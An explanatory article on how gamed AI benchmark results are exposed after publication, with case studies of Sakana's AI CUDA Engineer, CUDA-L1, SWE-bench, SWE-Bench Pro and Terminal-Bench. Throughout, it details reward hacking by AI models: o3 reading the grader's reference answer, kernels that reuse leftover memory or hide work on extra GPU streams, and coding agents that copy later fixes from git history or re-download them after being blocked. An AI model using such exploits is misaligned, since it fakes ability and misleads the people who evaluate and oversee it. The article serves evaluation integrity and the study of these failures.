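# How gamed AI results are caught after publication by outside experts

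## What a gamed result is and where it could be caught

Claims about what an AI system can do usually rest on a score. Researchers give the system a fixed set of tasks (a benchmark), a program checks the answers, and the percentage correct goes into a paper, a product announcement or a public ranking (a leaderboard). In some fields the result is instead a speed-up, a count of new materials or a finished proof. Any of these results is evidence of an ability only if the system needed that ability to get it.

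A gamed result is a reported score achieved in a way that the evaluation rewards but that does not show the claimed ability. The specific weakness that makes this possible is the exploit. The definition does not depend on intent. The system or its developers may have looked for the exploit, or nobody may have known it was there. Two government bodies that test AI models use similar definitions. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define cheating by the gap between what a task should measure and how its designers implemented it. According to CAISI's *Background* to that post, only the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement, regardless of whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses "cheating" without implying deceit in *Cheating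 behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Both bodies write about models, but people and accidents can also produce gamed results.

### Three sources

Sometimes the system exploits its grader. This is reward hacking: scoring well by working on how the grading happens instead of doing the task. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, describes a clean case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. It asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The grading code had already computed the known correct answer, the reference solution, in order to compare it with o3's output. o3's program searched back through the chain of function calls that had started it, found the reference solution and returned it. It also disabled the synchronisation step on which the timing depended, so the run looked almost infinitely fast as well as correct. (Strictly, a model earns no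 reward during an evaluation. METR takes the behaviour as evidence of a habit from training, where it did.)

In other cases the developers choose a flattering procedure. They often do this with the baseline, the existing method or untrained model against which they measure an improvement. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a new training algorithm whose inventors reported a gain over a widely used one. Another researcher found that the inventors had tuned the older algorithm badly. The choice of tasks can also raise a score. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software bugs, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records that GPT-5's published score covered 477 of them and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 489. Developers usually omit tasks for an innocent reason, which is that some do not run on their machines (Epoch itself leaves out 16). Still, 350 solved tasks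 make 70.0% of 500 and 73.4% of 477. In the most extreme cases, developers put the answers in the system being tested. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of command-line tasks, and its team's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that one company stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. The company later apologised publicly.

Sometimes a bug inflates a score and nobody notices. The forum post *every benchmark is broken* describes a programming benchmark whose makers praised a competition site's rigorous test cases but then shipped a different set that let some wrong solutions pass. Bugs can also lower scores. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, found defects in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and after repairs the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points. Bugs that inflate scores are probably more likely to survive, since a team has much more reason to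 look for a fault when its score is disappointing.

Only reward hacking and flattering procedures involve optimisation against the measure. A training process, or a person trying one set-up after another, keeps whatever raises the score and tends to find a new exploit after somebody closes the old one. An unnoticed bug stays fixed once somebody fixes it, though a capable system may stumble on it and exploit it before then. Data leakage, where information about the test answers reaches the system during training or testing, can come from any of the three sources: a model looks the answers up, a developer builds them into the system, or somebody forgets to delete a file.

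Outsiders usually cannot tell at first which of these they are looking at. One entry on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard came from an agent whose developers had uploaded the folder of tests along with it. The developers said this was an accident of how they had ported their code, and the leaderboard's team removed the entry but invited them to resubmit. In another case, described in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues examined 364 trajectories from the top entry, each the full record of an agent's steps, commands and outputs on one task. They found correct answers in an instruction file that the agent read before starting work, and concluded that the developers' software had been covertly supplying them. Terminal-Bench's team, which also had access to the trajectories, lists the same entry under cheating by submitters, but says the agent itself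 downloaded solutions from the internet and wrote them into the file. The team's remedy was to score those trials as zero, which is what its rules prescribe for reward hacking by a model.

### From experiment to public claim

In a hypothetical case, a benchmark has 100 programming tasks, each worth one point. A system solves 40 of them, copies the answers to 30 more from a file somebody left in the test environment, and fails the remaining 30. The developers report a score of 70%. Something similar happened with Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. CAISI discovered that agents had found a solution string that someone had accidentally included in a configuration file.

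The first chance to catch a gamed result is in the authors' own tests. The authors have the paper, the code, the data, the test environment and all 100 trajectories, but they may have no reason to look. METR found some of its cases by inspecting runs with abnormally high scores. That works when a score has no ceiling, but not when each task is simply passed or failed, as all 100 tasks are here, because a copied pass looks the same as a legitimate one. A total of 70 looks odd only to someone who expected about 40.

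The next stage is the evaluation harness, the code that runs the system on the tasks, checks its output and computes the score. A typical harness compares final outputs with the reference solution or runs a set of tests on them. A correct answer passes these checks even if it was copied, so the harness computes 70. Its designers can block particular ways of cheating. The scoring code of SWE-bench Verified restores the test files before grading, and CAISI saw several models edit those files and gain nothing by it. The designers could also keep the answers on a separate machine. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) uses a fictional benchmark that does this as an example, and warns that breaking the environment may still be easier than solving the task. Some teams add an LLM judge, a language model that grades or inspects another system's work, and let it read the trajectories,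 but such judges both miss cases and raise false alarms. Mathematics has a stricter kind of harness in formal verification, which checks a proof mechanically in a language such as Lean. It confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement as written, but not that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant.

The next stage is internal review, which is the least visible to outsiders. Colleagues typically get a draft and a table of results, and can open the trajectories if they ask. AISI reports that its staff manually review transcripts for all the capability evaluations they publish. CAISI's staff had too many transcripts to read them all, as *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains, so they used language models to search them and then checked the hits by hand.

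In the invented example even light reading would do. Of the 70 passing trajectories 30 contain copying, so a colleague who opens five at random has a 95% chance of landing on at least one:

$$1 - \binom{40}{5}\Big/\binom{70}{5} \approx 0.95$$

Real rates are often far lower. CAISI found that o4-mini, another OpenAI model, passed the tests without a proper fix on 5 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. A reader who picked five of those 498 trajectories at random would have about a 5% chance of seeing at least one of the five cases. The reader must also recognise the trick, which according to METR can take familiarity with the task and a careful reading of the code.

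If the result is in a paper, it then goes to peer review. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, reviewers get nine pages of main text, with references, a checklist and optional appendices (NeurIPS, 2026). The organisers encourage authors to upload code, in an archive of up to 100 MB, but do not require it. Their guidelines for the archive mention training code, evaluation code and a list of dependencies, but not trajectories. Reviewers need not read any of the supplementary material, and anyone who runs the code should use an isolated environment, since nobody has vetted it. How well reviewers do under these conditions has to be measured. In the example, a reviewer who reads only the paper sees the number 70 and a description of how the authors got it. A reviewer who opens the archive might notice the answer file, if the authors included the test environment.

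A score without a paper may appear on a leaderboard, where the available material varies widely. Terminal-Bench now requires trajectories for every passing trial and runs a judge over them, which would give it enough information to tell 70 from 40. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, HAL, a leaderboard at Princeton University, uses a tick to mark results that its own team has reproduced, and visitors can download traces of the runs. Reproducing a result guards against invented numbers and misreported settings. It is less effective against the answer file, because a faithful rerun gives 70 again if the file is still in the environment.

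Release is the last checkpoint. It multiplies the people who can look, while the material stays whatever the authors chose to publish. For the invented test, the difference comes out like this:

| Material in hand | What a careful reader can establish |
|---|---|
| Paper only | The reported 70 |
| Final answers to each task | 70, with some suspicion if answers match the reference solution word for word |
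| Harness code and test environment | The stored answers were within reach; how often the system used them remains open |
| Trajectories of the passing tasks | 40 solved, 30 copied |
| A rerun without the answer file | 40, or somewhat more |

The system has shown that it can solve 40 tasks, but its ability could be somewhat higher because it might have solved some of the tasks with stored answers unaided. Dropping those 30 tasks would give 40 out of 70, or 57%, which would overstate its ability if they were harder than the rest. Anyone correcting a real score also has to decide how to treat the affected results. For the Terminal-Bench entry with answers in its instruction file, Stein and colleagues replaced the results of the affected trials with those of the next-best entry using the same model. The score fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, and the entry dropped from first place to fourteenth. Scoring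 those trials as zero would have given an equal or lower figure.

### Channels of post-publication scrutiny

Post-publication scrutiny is checking by outsiders after a paper, model, leaderboard entry or announcement becomes public. Social media is the quickest channel. Anyone can post a suspicious line of code, and the authors may answer the same day. Schaeffer and colleagues call this "digital frontier justice" because no independent expert checks the criticism, nothing guarantees that the posts will survive, and the size of a critic's audience can matter more than the argument. They add that the researcher who found the badly tuned baseline never documented it outside Twitter because he thought the field would not value a publication about it.

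A GitHub issue is a public thread attached to a project's code on GitHub, where most researchers share theirs. It reaches the people who can fix the fault, and others can test the complaint against the code. Someone who reads only the paper will probably never see it. Blog posts have room for a full argument, with reruns and data, but nobody has to review them, which is also true of GitHub issues. Maintainers do act on such reports, and Terminal-Bench openly relies on its community to detect cheating after the fact. Some conferences also allow public comments on the review site OpenReview, but Schaeffer and colleagues think these comments are seen by too few people and carry too little weight to correct the record.

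Journals have a formal procedure for handling criticism of published articles. Under Springer Nature's policy, *Corrections, Retractions and Matters Arising*, a critic can submit a comment based on what was known when the article was written. The editors may send the comment to peer review and then publish it, and they invite the original authors to publish a reply alongside it. Editors can also issue a correction if the article's conclusion still holds, a retraction if the fault substantially undermines it, or an expression of concern, often during an investigation. All of these link to the article, and the article links back, so later readers can find them.

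Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, which have few of these procedures. The largest conferences generally cannot attach a correction to an accepted paper or force its authors to withdraw it, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. The nearest thing to a formal channel is the reproduction paper, in which others try to obtain a published result again, from the authors' materials or from scratch. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge has collected such studies since 2018. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announcement made it an official track of the conference for the first time and expressly welcomed failed reproductions. The process is slow by design, because NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires that a journal, TMLR, accept each study first. The call also limits the targets to papers from leading conferences and journals since 2025. Leaderboard maintainers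 can take down an entry. When a company announces a result without a paper, there is no editor to contact, so critics have to rely on posts, issue trackers and blogs.

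## Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer: a speed-up disproved on social media

In February 2025, users of X, formerly Twitter, took about a day to disprove a performance claim by Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up. Sakana had announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write code for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Sakana said this code was 10 to 100 times faster than common operations in PyTorch, the library most researchers use to build their models. Some of the code was fast because it skipped the computation that Sakana was timing.

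### What a kernel is and how to test one

A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. A kernel is a short program that many of them run at once, each on its own piece of the data. To add two lists of a million numbers, each running copy of the kernel can add one pair. CUDA is the platform on which programmers write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs. Most researchers never write one, because PyTorch comes with kernels that specialists have already tuned. A custom kernel can still be faster, often because it fuses several operations into one pass, which reduces reads and writes to memory.

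Sakana's system worked on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 PyTorch operations that range from single steps to whole neural networks. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models translated each operation into CUDA and then proposed 40 variants of it. The models received up to five earlier correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, and tried to improve on them.

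The evaluation harness has to establish whether each variant is correct and how fast it is. For correctness, it feeds the same random numbers to the variant and to PyTorch and compares the two outputs entry by entry. It tolerates small differences, because computers round as they go, and a kernel that adds numbers in a different order gets slightly different last digits. For speed, it runs both versions many times after a few warm-up runs and takes the ratio:

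$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\text{time of the PyTorch version}}{\text{time of the new kernel}}$$

A value of 2 means twice as fast, and 0.5 means half as fast. Timing GPU code is harder than timing an ordinary program because the main program sends work to the GPU and continues without waiting for the result. A poorly written timing harness can therefore stop the clock before the GPU has finished.

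### Two days in February

Sakana's thread on X began at 01:28 UTC on 20 February, according to the timestamp encoded in the post's identification number. Four hours later, at 05:29, a user called @main_horse challenged the speed-ups. Lange and colleagues had released about 30,000 kernels with the PyTorch version of each task, so anyone with a suitable GPU could easily run the two side by side. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to All Global News' *Sakana AI Training Claims Walked Back*.

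At 09:44 Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, posted that he thought the code contained a subtle error, and that two timing runs with wildly different results should have made Sakana stop and think. Tri Dao, who created the widely used FlashAttention kernels, joined the discussion at 16:23 and reportedly put one result at about 30 times the theoretical maximum.

Sakana seems to have responded first with an amended version of the paper and then with a statement on X, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) dates to 22 February. In the amended paper, Sakana thanks @main_horse for helping to discover that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", and says that the exploit let kernels avoid the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases". In the statement, Sakana changed this to "a number of cases" and added that the system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's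 tasks. It apologised to readers and promised to revise the paper and its results.

Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* summarises a later report in Nikkei Asia. Ha, the company's chief executive, expected the real gain to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", which means 1.1 to 2 times as fast. (Both news summaries describe the original claim as one about faster training. Sakana's paper covers only inference, the running of a finished model.)

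The headline overstated even Sakana's own results. The paper gives a median speed-up of 1.52 times, but only over the 186 tasks where the new kernel at least matched PyTorch. Over all 250 tasks, the median was 1.34. Only a few kernels showed gains of 10 to 100 times, and specialists focused on those.

### How a kernel that computes nothing can pass

Sakana's statement does not explain the memory exploit in detail. Halfacree (2025) is slightly more specific in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, saying that the system reused results from an earlier PyTorch run. The way PyTorch manages GPU memory makes this possible.

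Requesting new memory from the GPU's driver is slow, so PyTorch keeps the blocks that a program has finished with and reuses them without erasing them. A new "empty" matrix therefore contains whatever numbers were last stored in its block. This is normally harmless because the program overwrites every entry.

The harness still needs the reference solution for the comparison, so the numbers left behind have to be a second copy of the answer. One KernelBench task, the multiplication of two lower-triangular matrices (those with only zeros above the diagonal), shows how a second copy could arise. A tiny version looks like this:

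$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\5&6\end{pmatrix},\qquad AB=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\23&18\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that the reference code multiplies the matrices and then, as a separate step, sets everything above the diagonal to zero. The test could go as follows:

1. PyTorch computes $AB$ and writes 4, 0, 23, 18 into memory block 1.
2. It clears the entries above the diagonal and writes the result into block 2. The only such entry was already zero, so block 2 holds the same four numbers. The harness keeps block 2 as the reference solution.
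3. Nothing needs block 1 any more, so PyTorch marks it as free. The numbers stay where they are.
4. The new kernel's code asks for an empty 2×2 matrix for its output, and PyTorch gives it block 1.
5. The kernel writes nothing.
6. The harness compares block 1 with block 2, finds 4, 0, 23, 18 in both, and records a correct answer.

The kernel is also extremely fast, since it has done no work. Its code may look normal. A kernel with a mistake in its launch settings may never start, and the program carries on unless the surrounding code checks for that error. This can happen without the language model or anyone at Sakana thinking of the trick, because among 40 variants, one that fails this way gets the best time and becomes an example for the next round.

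Running the new kernel before the reference exposes the exploit, because memory then holds no fresh answer for the kernel to reuse, and a kernel that writes nothing will almost certainly fail. Filling the output block with nonsense before the new kernel runs also works. Both tests take a few lines of code, although somebody has to suspect the result before trying them. One Japanese commenter, in a post collected by Scrapbox, was therefore too generous in defending Sakana on the ground that a flaw like this can only be discovered afterwards.

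### Why specialists were suspicious

Sakana's results page claimed a speed-up of 147 for the lower-triangular task and 381 for instance normalisation, an operation that rescales data inside a network. A GPU specialist can reject the first of these on paper. Let $u$ be the share of the chip's peak arithmetic rate that PyTorch already achieves. A kernel that does the same arithmetic can be at most $1/u$ times faster. A clever kernel could also skip the multiplications by zero. An ordinary product of two $N \times N$ matrices takes $N^3$ multiplications, and skipping the zeros leaves $N(N+1)(N+2)/6$, about a sixth. The ceiling is therefore

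$$\text{speed-up} \;\le\; \frac{1}{u}\cdot\frac{6N^3}{N(N+1)(N+2)} \;<\; \frac{6}{u}$$

A speed-up of 147 would require $u$ below 6/147, or about 4%. PyTorch's multiplication of large matrices is well above that, because it relies on code that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for years. (Less precise arithmetic would raise the ceiling but reduce accuracy somewhat.) Lange and colleagues note that this tuning made matrix multiplication hard to improve. Even for experts, doubling the speed of a good kernel is a major achievement. Lange and colleagues cite FlashAttention 2, which reached 35% of one GPU's theoretical maximum, and its successor, which reached 75% and was therefore 1.5 to 2 times faster.

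Beyer's remark about the two timing runs required a different kind of experience. A general reader who sees two different timings will probably blame noise, or even be reassured that somebody measured twice. In *CUDA-L1*, a later project of the same kind, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that timings do vary considerably between runs of identical code, especially when other jobs share the GPU. But engineers know roughly how large the noise should be. Li and colleagues repeat the measurement of any suspiciously large speed-up on a second GPU of the same type and accept it only if the two results agree to within 10%. If two timings of one kernel differ wildly, most likely at least one of them measured something else, such as a kernel that never ran.

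In the amended paper, the record speed-up for instance normalisation fell from 381 times to 4.13 times, and the record for the lower-triangular task fell from 147 times to about 4.5 times. The first working kernel for that task ran at 0.36 times PyTorch's speed, close to the threefold slowdown reported on X.

### Constant answers and wasteful baselines

The amended abstract still claimed speed-ups of at least 50-fold, now for fused 3D convolutions and for multiplication by a diagonal matrix. These speed-ups come from the design of the tasks, not from leftover memory, as Sakana's own researchers later explained. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out that KernelBench checks each kernel on a single input configuration, with fixed sizes and one way of setting up the network, so a kernel that is correct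 only in that configuration passes.

In some tasks the correct output hardly depends on the input at all. One of the fused convolutions averages its results down to a single number at each position and then applies softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1:

$$\text{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

If the list has only one entry, its share is always 1, whatever the convolution produces. One kernel exploited this by writing a constant to every position, and it ran 123.6 times as fast as PyTorch. Its code still contains the loops for the convolution, but nothing uses their result, so a compiler would normally delete them. The output is correct for this task, but the speed-up is no evidence that a language model can make a convolution faster.

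Another of the fused convolutions averages data that the network has just normalised. In a freshly initialised network, that average depends only on a few stored parameters, so a kernel can again skip the convolution. After training, the parameters differ from channel to channel, and the shortcut generally gives a wrong answer. A test would miss this error if it used only the default settings instead of several different initialisations.

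Small outputs cause a similar problem. If every correct value lies between −0.01 and 0.01 and the harness tolerates differences of 0.01, a kernel that returns all zeros passes. Softmax over many thousands of entries is an example, since each output is tiny. Testing more random inputs of the same kind would not help, because the zeros would pass every time.

The problem with the diagonal task is its weak baseline. Multiplying a diagonal matrix by another matrix only requires multiplying each row of the second matrix by a single number. KernelBench's PyTorch version instead builds the full diagonal matrix, which is almost all zeros, and performs an ordinary matrix multiplication. For an $N \times N$ diagonal matrix and an $N \times M$ matrix, this takes $N^2M$ multiplications when $NM$ would be enough. Sakana's later kernel was 51 times as fast and gives correct answers on any input, but a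 researcher could make the same saving by changing one line of the PyTorch code, without using CUDA.

### What Sakana changed, and what was left

The later paper introduces a new benchmark, robust-kbench. Its harness tests each kernel with several input sizes, initialisations and random seeds, and tolerates differences of only 0.00001. It measures speed in more than one way and averages 2,000 runs after 25 warm-up runs. Language models screen the code before it reaches a GPU. On small test sets they judged compilation errors with 82% accuracy, memory errors with 80% and numerical errors with 73%, so the benchmark still relies mainly on tests on real hardware to catch errors.

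Lange and colleagues also reran an improved version of their system on 200 of the old KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13, or 1.49 without the tasks they considered contaminated. The system used newer models and wrote new kernels, so these results don't correct the February figures. The lower average also depends on which tasks one excludes. Their lists contain 88 of the 200, whereas METR, which had examined KernelBench that February, found about 40 problematic tasks in the whole benchmark. For most of the 88, the only objection is that the baseline is inefficient, and a language model made that judgment. Still, 1.49 is in the middle of the range that Ha had predicted.

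The team reports results for twelve kernels on robust-kbench. The table shows a selection, measured on an H100, the GPU Sakana also used in February. The last column compares each kernel with torch.compile, a PyTorch feature that automatically fuses and optimises operations.

| Operation | Speed-up over plain PyTorch | Speed-up over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 12.52 | 0.18 |
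| Normalisation step of a Llama language model | 3.93 | 2.39 |
| Convolution and pooling for a small image classifier | 3.40 | 5.49 |
| Block of a ResNet image network | 2.49 | 2.59 |
| Linear layer, training step | 1.19 | 1.84 |
| Feed-forward block of a Llama language model | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.91 | 24.87 |

Most of these are ordinary engineering gains, and their size depends heavily on the baseline. The cross-entropy kernel is slightly slower than plain PyTorch but 25 times as fast as torch.compile, because automatic compilation slowed that small operation down. The layer-normalisation kernel shows the largest gain over plain PyTorch but a fivefold slowdown against torch.compile. (According to a note in the appendix, the team reports this operation's speed-up over torch.compile, but that does not fit the table.) The layer-normalisation kernel and one for a small linear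 layer also lost performance on input sizes that the system had not optimised for, while the ResNet kernel kept its advantage.

Sakana's announcement page now presents *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* in place of the original claim. But in November 2025, nine months after Sakana apologised, the separate results page still listed the speed-ups of 381 and 147.

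### CUDA-L1: the same benchmark, new exploits

CUDA-L1, which appeared in July 2025, had the same kind of problem. Its developers trained a language model by reinforcement learning on KernelBench, using the measured speed-up as the reward. Their first implementation reached an overall speed-up of 18. The version accepted for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, reports an average of 3.12 and a median of 1.42.

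Much of the difference comes from a timing exploit. A GPU can work through several queues of tasks, called streams, at once, but KernelBench timed only the main stream. The model learned to open additional streams and do the work there, so the clock stopped while the GPU was still busy. Li and colleagues found this in 82 of the 250 kernels. The developers call the resulting speed-up "entirely fake" on their *CUDA-L1* project page. Their fix makes the clock wait for every stream to finish.

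Users on GitHub found another exploit, which the paper calls lazy evaluation. The kernel's code returns an object that looks like a finished matrix but only stores the two inputs. The multiplication happens when other code reads the result. In KernelBench, the correctness check read it after the timer had stopped, so the answer was correct and the measured time was close to zero. The harness now checks that the output is an ordinary matrix with its own memory before it stops the timer.

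Another trick resembles Sakana's memory exploit. The model's code stored each result under the memory address of the input. When PyTorch later placed a different input at the same address, the code returned the old result without computing anything. This usually failed the correctness check, but in a few cases the old result was close enough to the correct one to pass. Li and colleagues decided that the five random inputs used in earlier work were too few and used 1,000 instead.

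It is unclear how much of the correction was due to outsiders. The paper credits GitHub users with finding the lazy-evaluation exploit and presents the stream exploit as the team's own discovery. But a reader in the *CUDA-L1* discussion on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, had also questioned the benchmarking. The developers replied that they had updated the code to address those concerns, and their list of changes included fixed timing and comparisons with stronger baselines.

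Even the revised average probably overstates the system's typical speed-up. Li and colleagues calculated it over all 250 tasks, including those that Sakana's researchers excluded, and one of the results they highlight is a 64-fold speed-up on the diagonal task with the wasteful baseline. A few such results can raise an average considerably. Their best kernel, with a 120-fold speed-up, adds almost 0.5 to the average by itself. The median of 1.42 better reflects the system's performance on a typical task.

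## SWE-bench: answers left in the project history, reported in a GitHub issue

Sakana's kernels passed their tests because an earlier computation had left its answer in the chip's memory. Coding agents also found leftover answers in SWE-bench, a standard test of whether AI can fix real software. Its test environments contained later versions of each project, including the fix the agent was supposed to write. A researcher at Meta reported this in a GitHub issue in September 2025, and the maintainers repaired the environments. The exploit has reappeared several times since, in outdated copies of the benchmark and in its successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

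### Where the answers were

SWE-bench consists of 2,294 problem reports from 12 popular Python projects, each paired with the change that resolved it, as Epoch AI explains in a post about running the benchmark. More than a third of the tasks come from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The agent receives the problem report and the project's files as they stood just before the change. It edits the files, and the harness then runs tests that the agent has not seen. The project's own developers wrote these tests. According to Epoch AI's analysis of the 500-task subset, SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark's builders kept only changes that also modified the project's tests. (Such tests can be too weak to reject a wrong fix, which is a separate problem.)

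All these projects keep their code in Git, a version-control system. Each time a developer records a change, Git stores a commit, which is a snapshot of the project with a short message and a pointer to the previous commit. Git also keeps references, which are labels for particular commits. They include branches, which move forward as work continues, and tags, which stay in place and usually mark a release, such as Django 4.0. Cloning a project copies all its commits, branches and tags, so a clone made in 2024 includes the fix for a bug from 2020 and all later commits.

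Epoch AI's post reproduces the script that prepared one Django task. Three of its commands were supposed to turn the clock back:

| Command | What it does | Where the later fix still is |
|---|---|---|
| `git clone` | Downloads the project with all its commits | In the files and in the stored history |
| `git reset --hard`, with the number of the old commit | Returns the files and the current branch to their state before the fix | In the stored history, under the labels for GitHub's branches and under the tags |
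| `git remote remove origin` | Deletes the address of the GitHub copy and the labels for its branches | In the stored history, under the tags |

After these steps, `git log` lists only the current commit and its ancestors, so the fix doesn't appear. But `git log --all` starts from every label, including the tags of releases made after the fix, so it lists the fix too. `git show` then prints the lines that the developers changed.

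Deleting the tags would not have been enough either. Git keeps commits for some time after they lose their labels, in case somebody wants them back, and the command `git fsck --lost-found` can find them. To remove the later commits, the script would have had to delete every label that pointed beyond the old commit, clear Git's log of where the labels used to point, and then run the clean-up that discards orphaned commits.

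### A warning, a report and a reply

In mid-2025, Epoch AI's only evaluation engineer wrote a long post about shrinking the benchmark's Docker images, the packaged environments in which the agents work. He was trying to save disk space, not find exploits. In his Django example, the project history took up 291 of the 330 megabytes specific to the task, which made him ask whether it should be there at all. He thought that agents should see the past, as a human developer would, but not the future, which they could reach through tags and orphaned commits. He considered this unlikely to be a problem yet, but thought it could become one with future models. This warning was correct in detail, but it was an aside in the post, and he left the history in because Epoch's public images were meant to be identical to the official ones.

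A few months later, Jacob Kahn of Meta opened issue 465 on SWE-bench's GitHub page, with example runs of agents doing what the post had described. In one, Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was working on a bug in pytest, a testing tool. It wrote that developers had already fixed the bug in later versions, so it should apply the same fix.

The maintainers described the fault as an ordinary bug. They had written code to hide the future commits and thought it was enough. In an online discussion, one of them said the bug had affected "a tiny fraction of existing agents in a tiny fraction of their runs". The same maintainer said they had read many trajectories and that only recent models seemed to use the loophole, perhaps because of habits from training. The maintainers issued new images without the future commits and promised a public website for browsing the trajectories, which until then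 people had to download from cloud storage.

Another participant objected that nobody had established how small the fraction was. The estimate relied on a comment that described only a quick preliminary search and said there was no way to check existing trajectories automatically. The critic was willing to believe that few runs were affected and only wanted to know whether anyone had confirmed it.

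The objection was fair, particularly since a rough check is easy. Developers at Xiaomi counted phrases such as `git log --all` in the trajectories of a model they were training, as they describe in their *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). A search like this counts some innocent commands and misses cheating that uses unusual ones, but it would have given the maintainers a rough count and a list of runs to read.

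### How long the flaw went unused

The tasks have been public since the end of 2023, according to SWE-rebench, a later benchmark of the same type, so issue 465 came about 20 months after release. For part of that time, hardly anyone could have exploited the flaw, because the first systems that researchers tested on SWE-bench had no command line for running `git log`. They received some of the project's files as text and wrote a patch in a single attempt. Agents that could run commands became common during 2024.

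The best-documented case of a model using the flaw before the GitHub issue reported it is Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in May 2025. On this evidence, the flaw probably went unused for well over a year and was then used for some months before anyone reported it. The unused period is less certain, because nobody had searched systematically for earlier cases.

The maintainers' explanation is plausible, though. Training reinforces any behavior that gets a patch past the tests, including looking up later commits in the project history. Xiaomi's developers trained Qwen3-32B, an older open model, on the unrepaired images and found that it tended to earn its reward by doing this. Another coding model's developers, the Qwen3-Coder-Next team, removed remotes, branches and tags from their training environments, but later in training their agents began to reconnect the project to GitHub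 or download its history again.

### IQuest-Coder and the outdated copies

Repairing a benchmark does not help people who still use an old copy. Around the start of 2026, IQuestLab announced IQuest-Coder, a coding model with only 40 billion parameters, and reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Two leading commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, had scored well below that, at 77.2% and 76.3%. Some readers immediately suspected that the developers had trained the model on the test data. But IQuestLab had published the agent's trajectories, and by 2 January users on X had used them to find the real cause, which was that the agent had been looking up future commits. One of SWE-bench's maintainers replied in the same thread that the current images no longer had this flaw.

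IQuestLab reran the test in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%, according to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*. The lab blamed outdated Docker images. The drop of 5.2 percentage points equals 26 of the 500 tasks, and it moved the model from clearly above both competitors to just below them. The model may have copied more than 26 fixes, because it could have solved some of the same tasks without copying in the second run.

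This correction came about four months after issue 465. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, later found in a 2026 audit that its copies of the images, like IQuestLab's, predated the repair. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, removed the history for its own tests of SWE-Bench Pro. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that the images in a widely used public registry might still contain the history. As late as July 2026, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* reported SWE-bench Verified runs in which models had found the human fix in the history and copied it. It also found several tasks in which the problem report itself described the fix, so models did not need to search for it.

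### The same fault in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro is a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. OpenAI encouraged the field to switch to it after giving up on SWE-bench Verified, and reports that the best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Its images also included project history from after the tasks' starting points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) lists two GitHub issues about this. A user called joe-needham filed number 7 in 2025, and Connor Adams filed number 93 in 2026.

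Adams works at Poolside, a company that trains coding models, and his team had found the exploit in one of its own results. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how the score of their Laguna M.1 model on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20% over a weekend during training. It reached about 64%, which put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team was immediately suspicious because the model had not improved in the same way on other benchmarks. In the trajectories, the model searched the project history for the name of a function, found the commit with the fix and printed it in full.

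Poolside's developers caught the gamed result themselves, before any outsider could have seen it. They could see how the scores had developed during training and that only one had jumped, whereas outsiders rarely get more than a finished model's single score on each benchmark. An outsider had described the fault publicly in issue 7 the year before, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge, but the images had still not been repaired. When the team checked other benchmarks, it found the same history in Multi-SWE-bench. The published images for SWE-PolyBench were clean, but the code for building them still had the flaw. In SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages, the extra branches had been removed but not the tags.

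Even with the history removed, the agents tried to download the project from GitHub. After Poolside blocked GitHub, they looked in web archives, in package registries and on BitBucket, another code-hosting site. Not all of these attempts worked. Blocking the entire internet was impractical because many tasks need it. One Terminal-Bench task, for example, requires the agent to download a YouTube video. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that all four agent benchmarks in the report were vulnerable to some extent, through the history or web searches. The company ran its published tests on repaired images, checked the trajectories with an LLM judge and by hand, and found no significant reward hacking.

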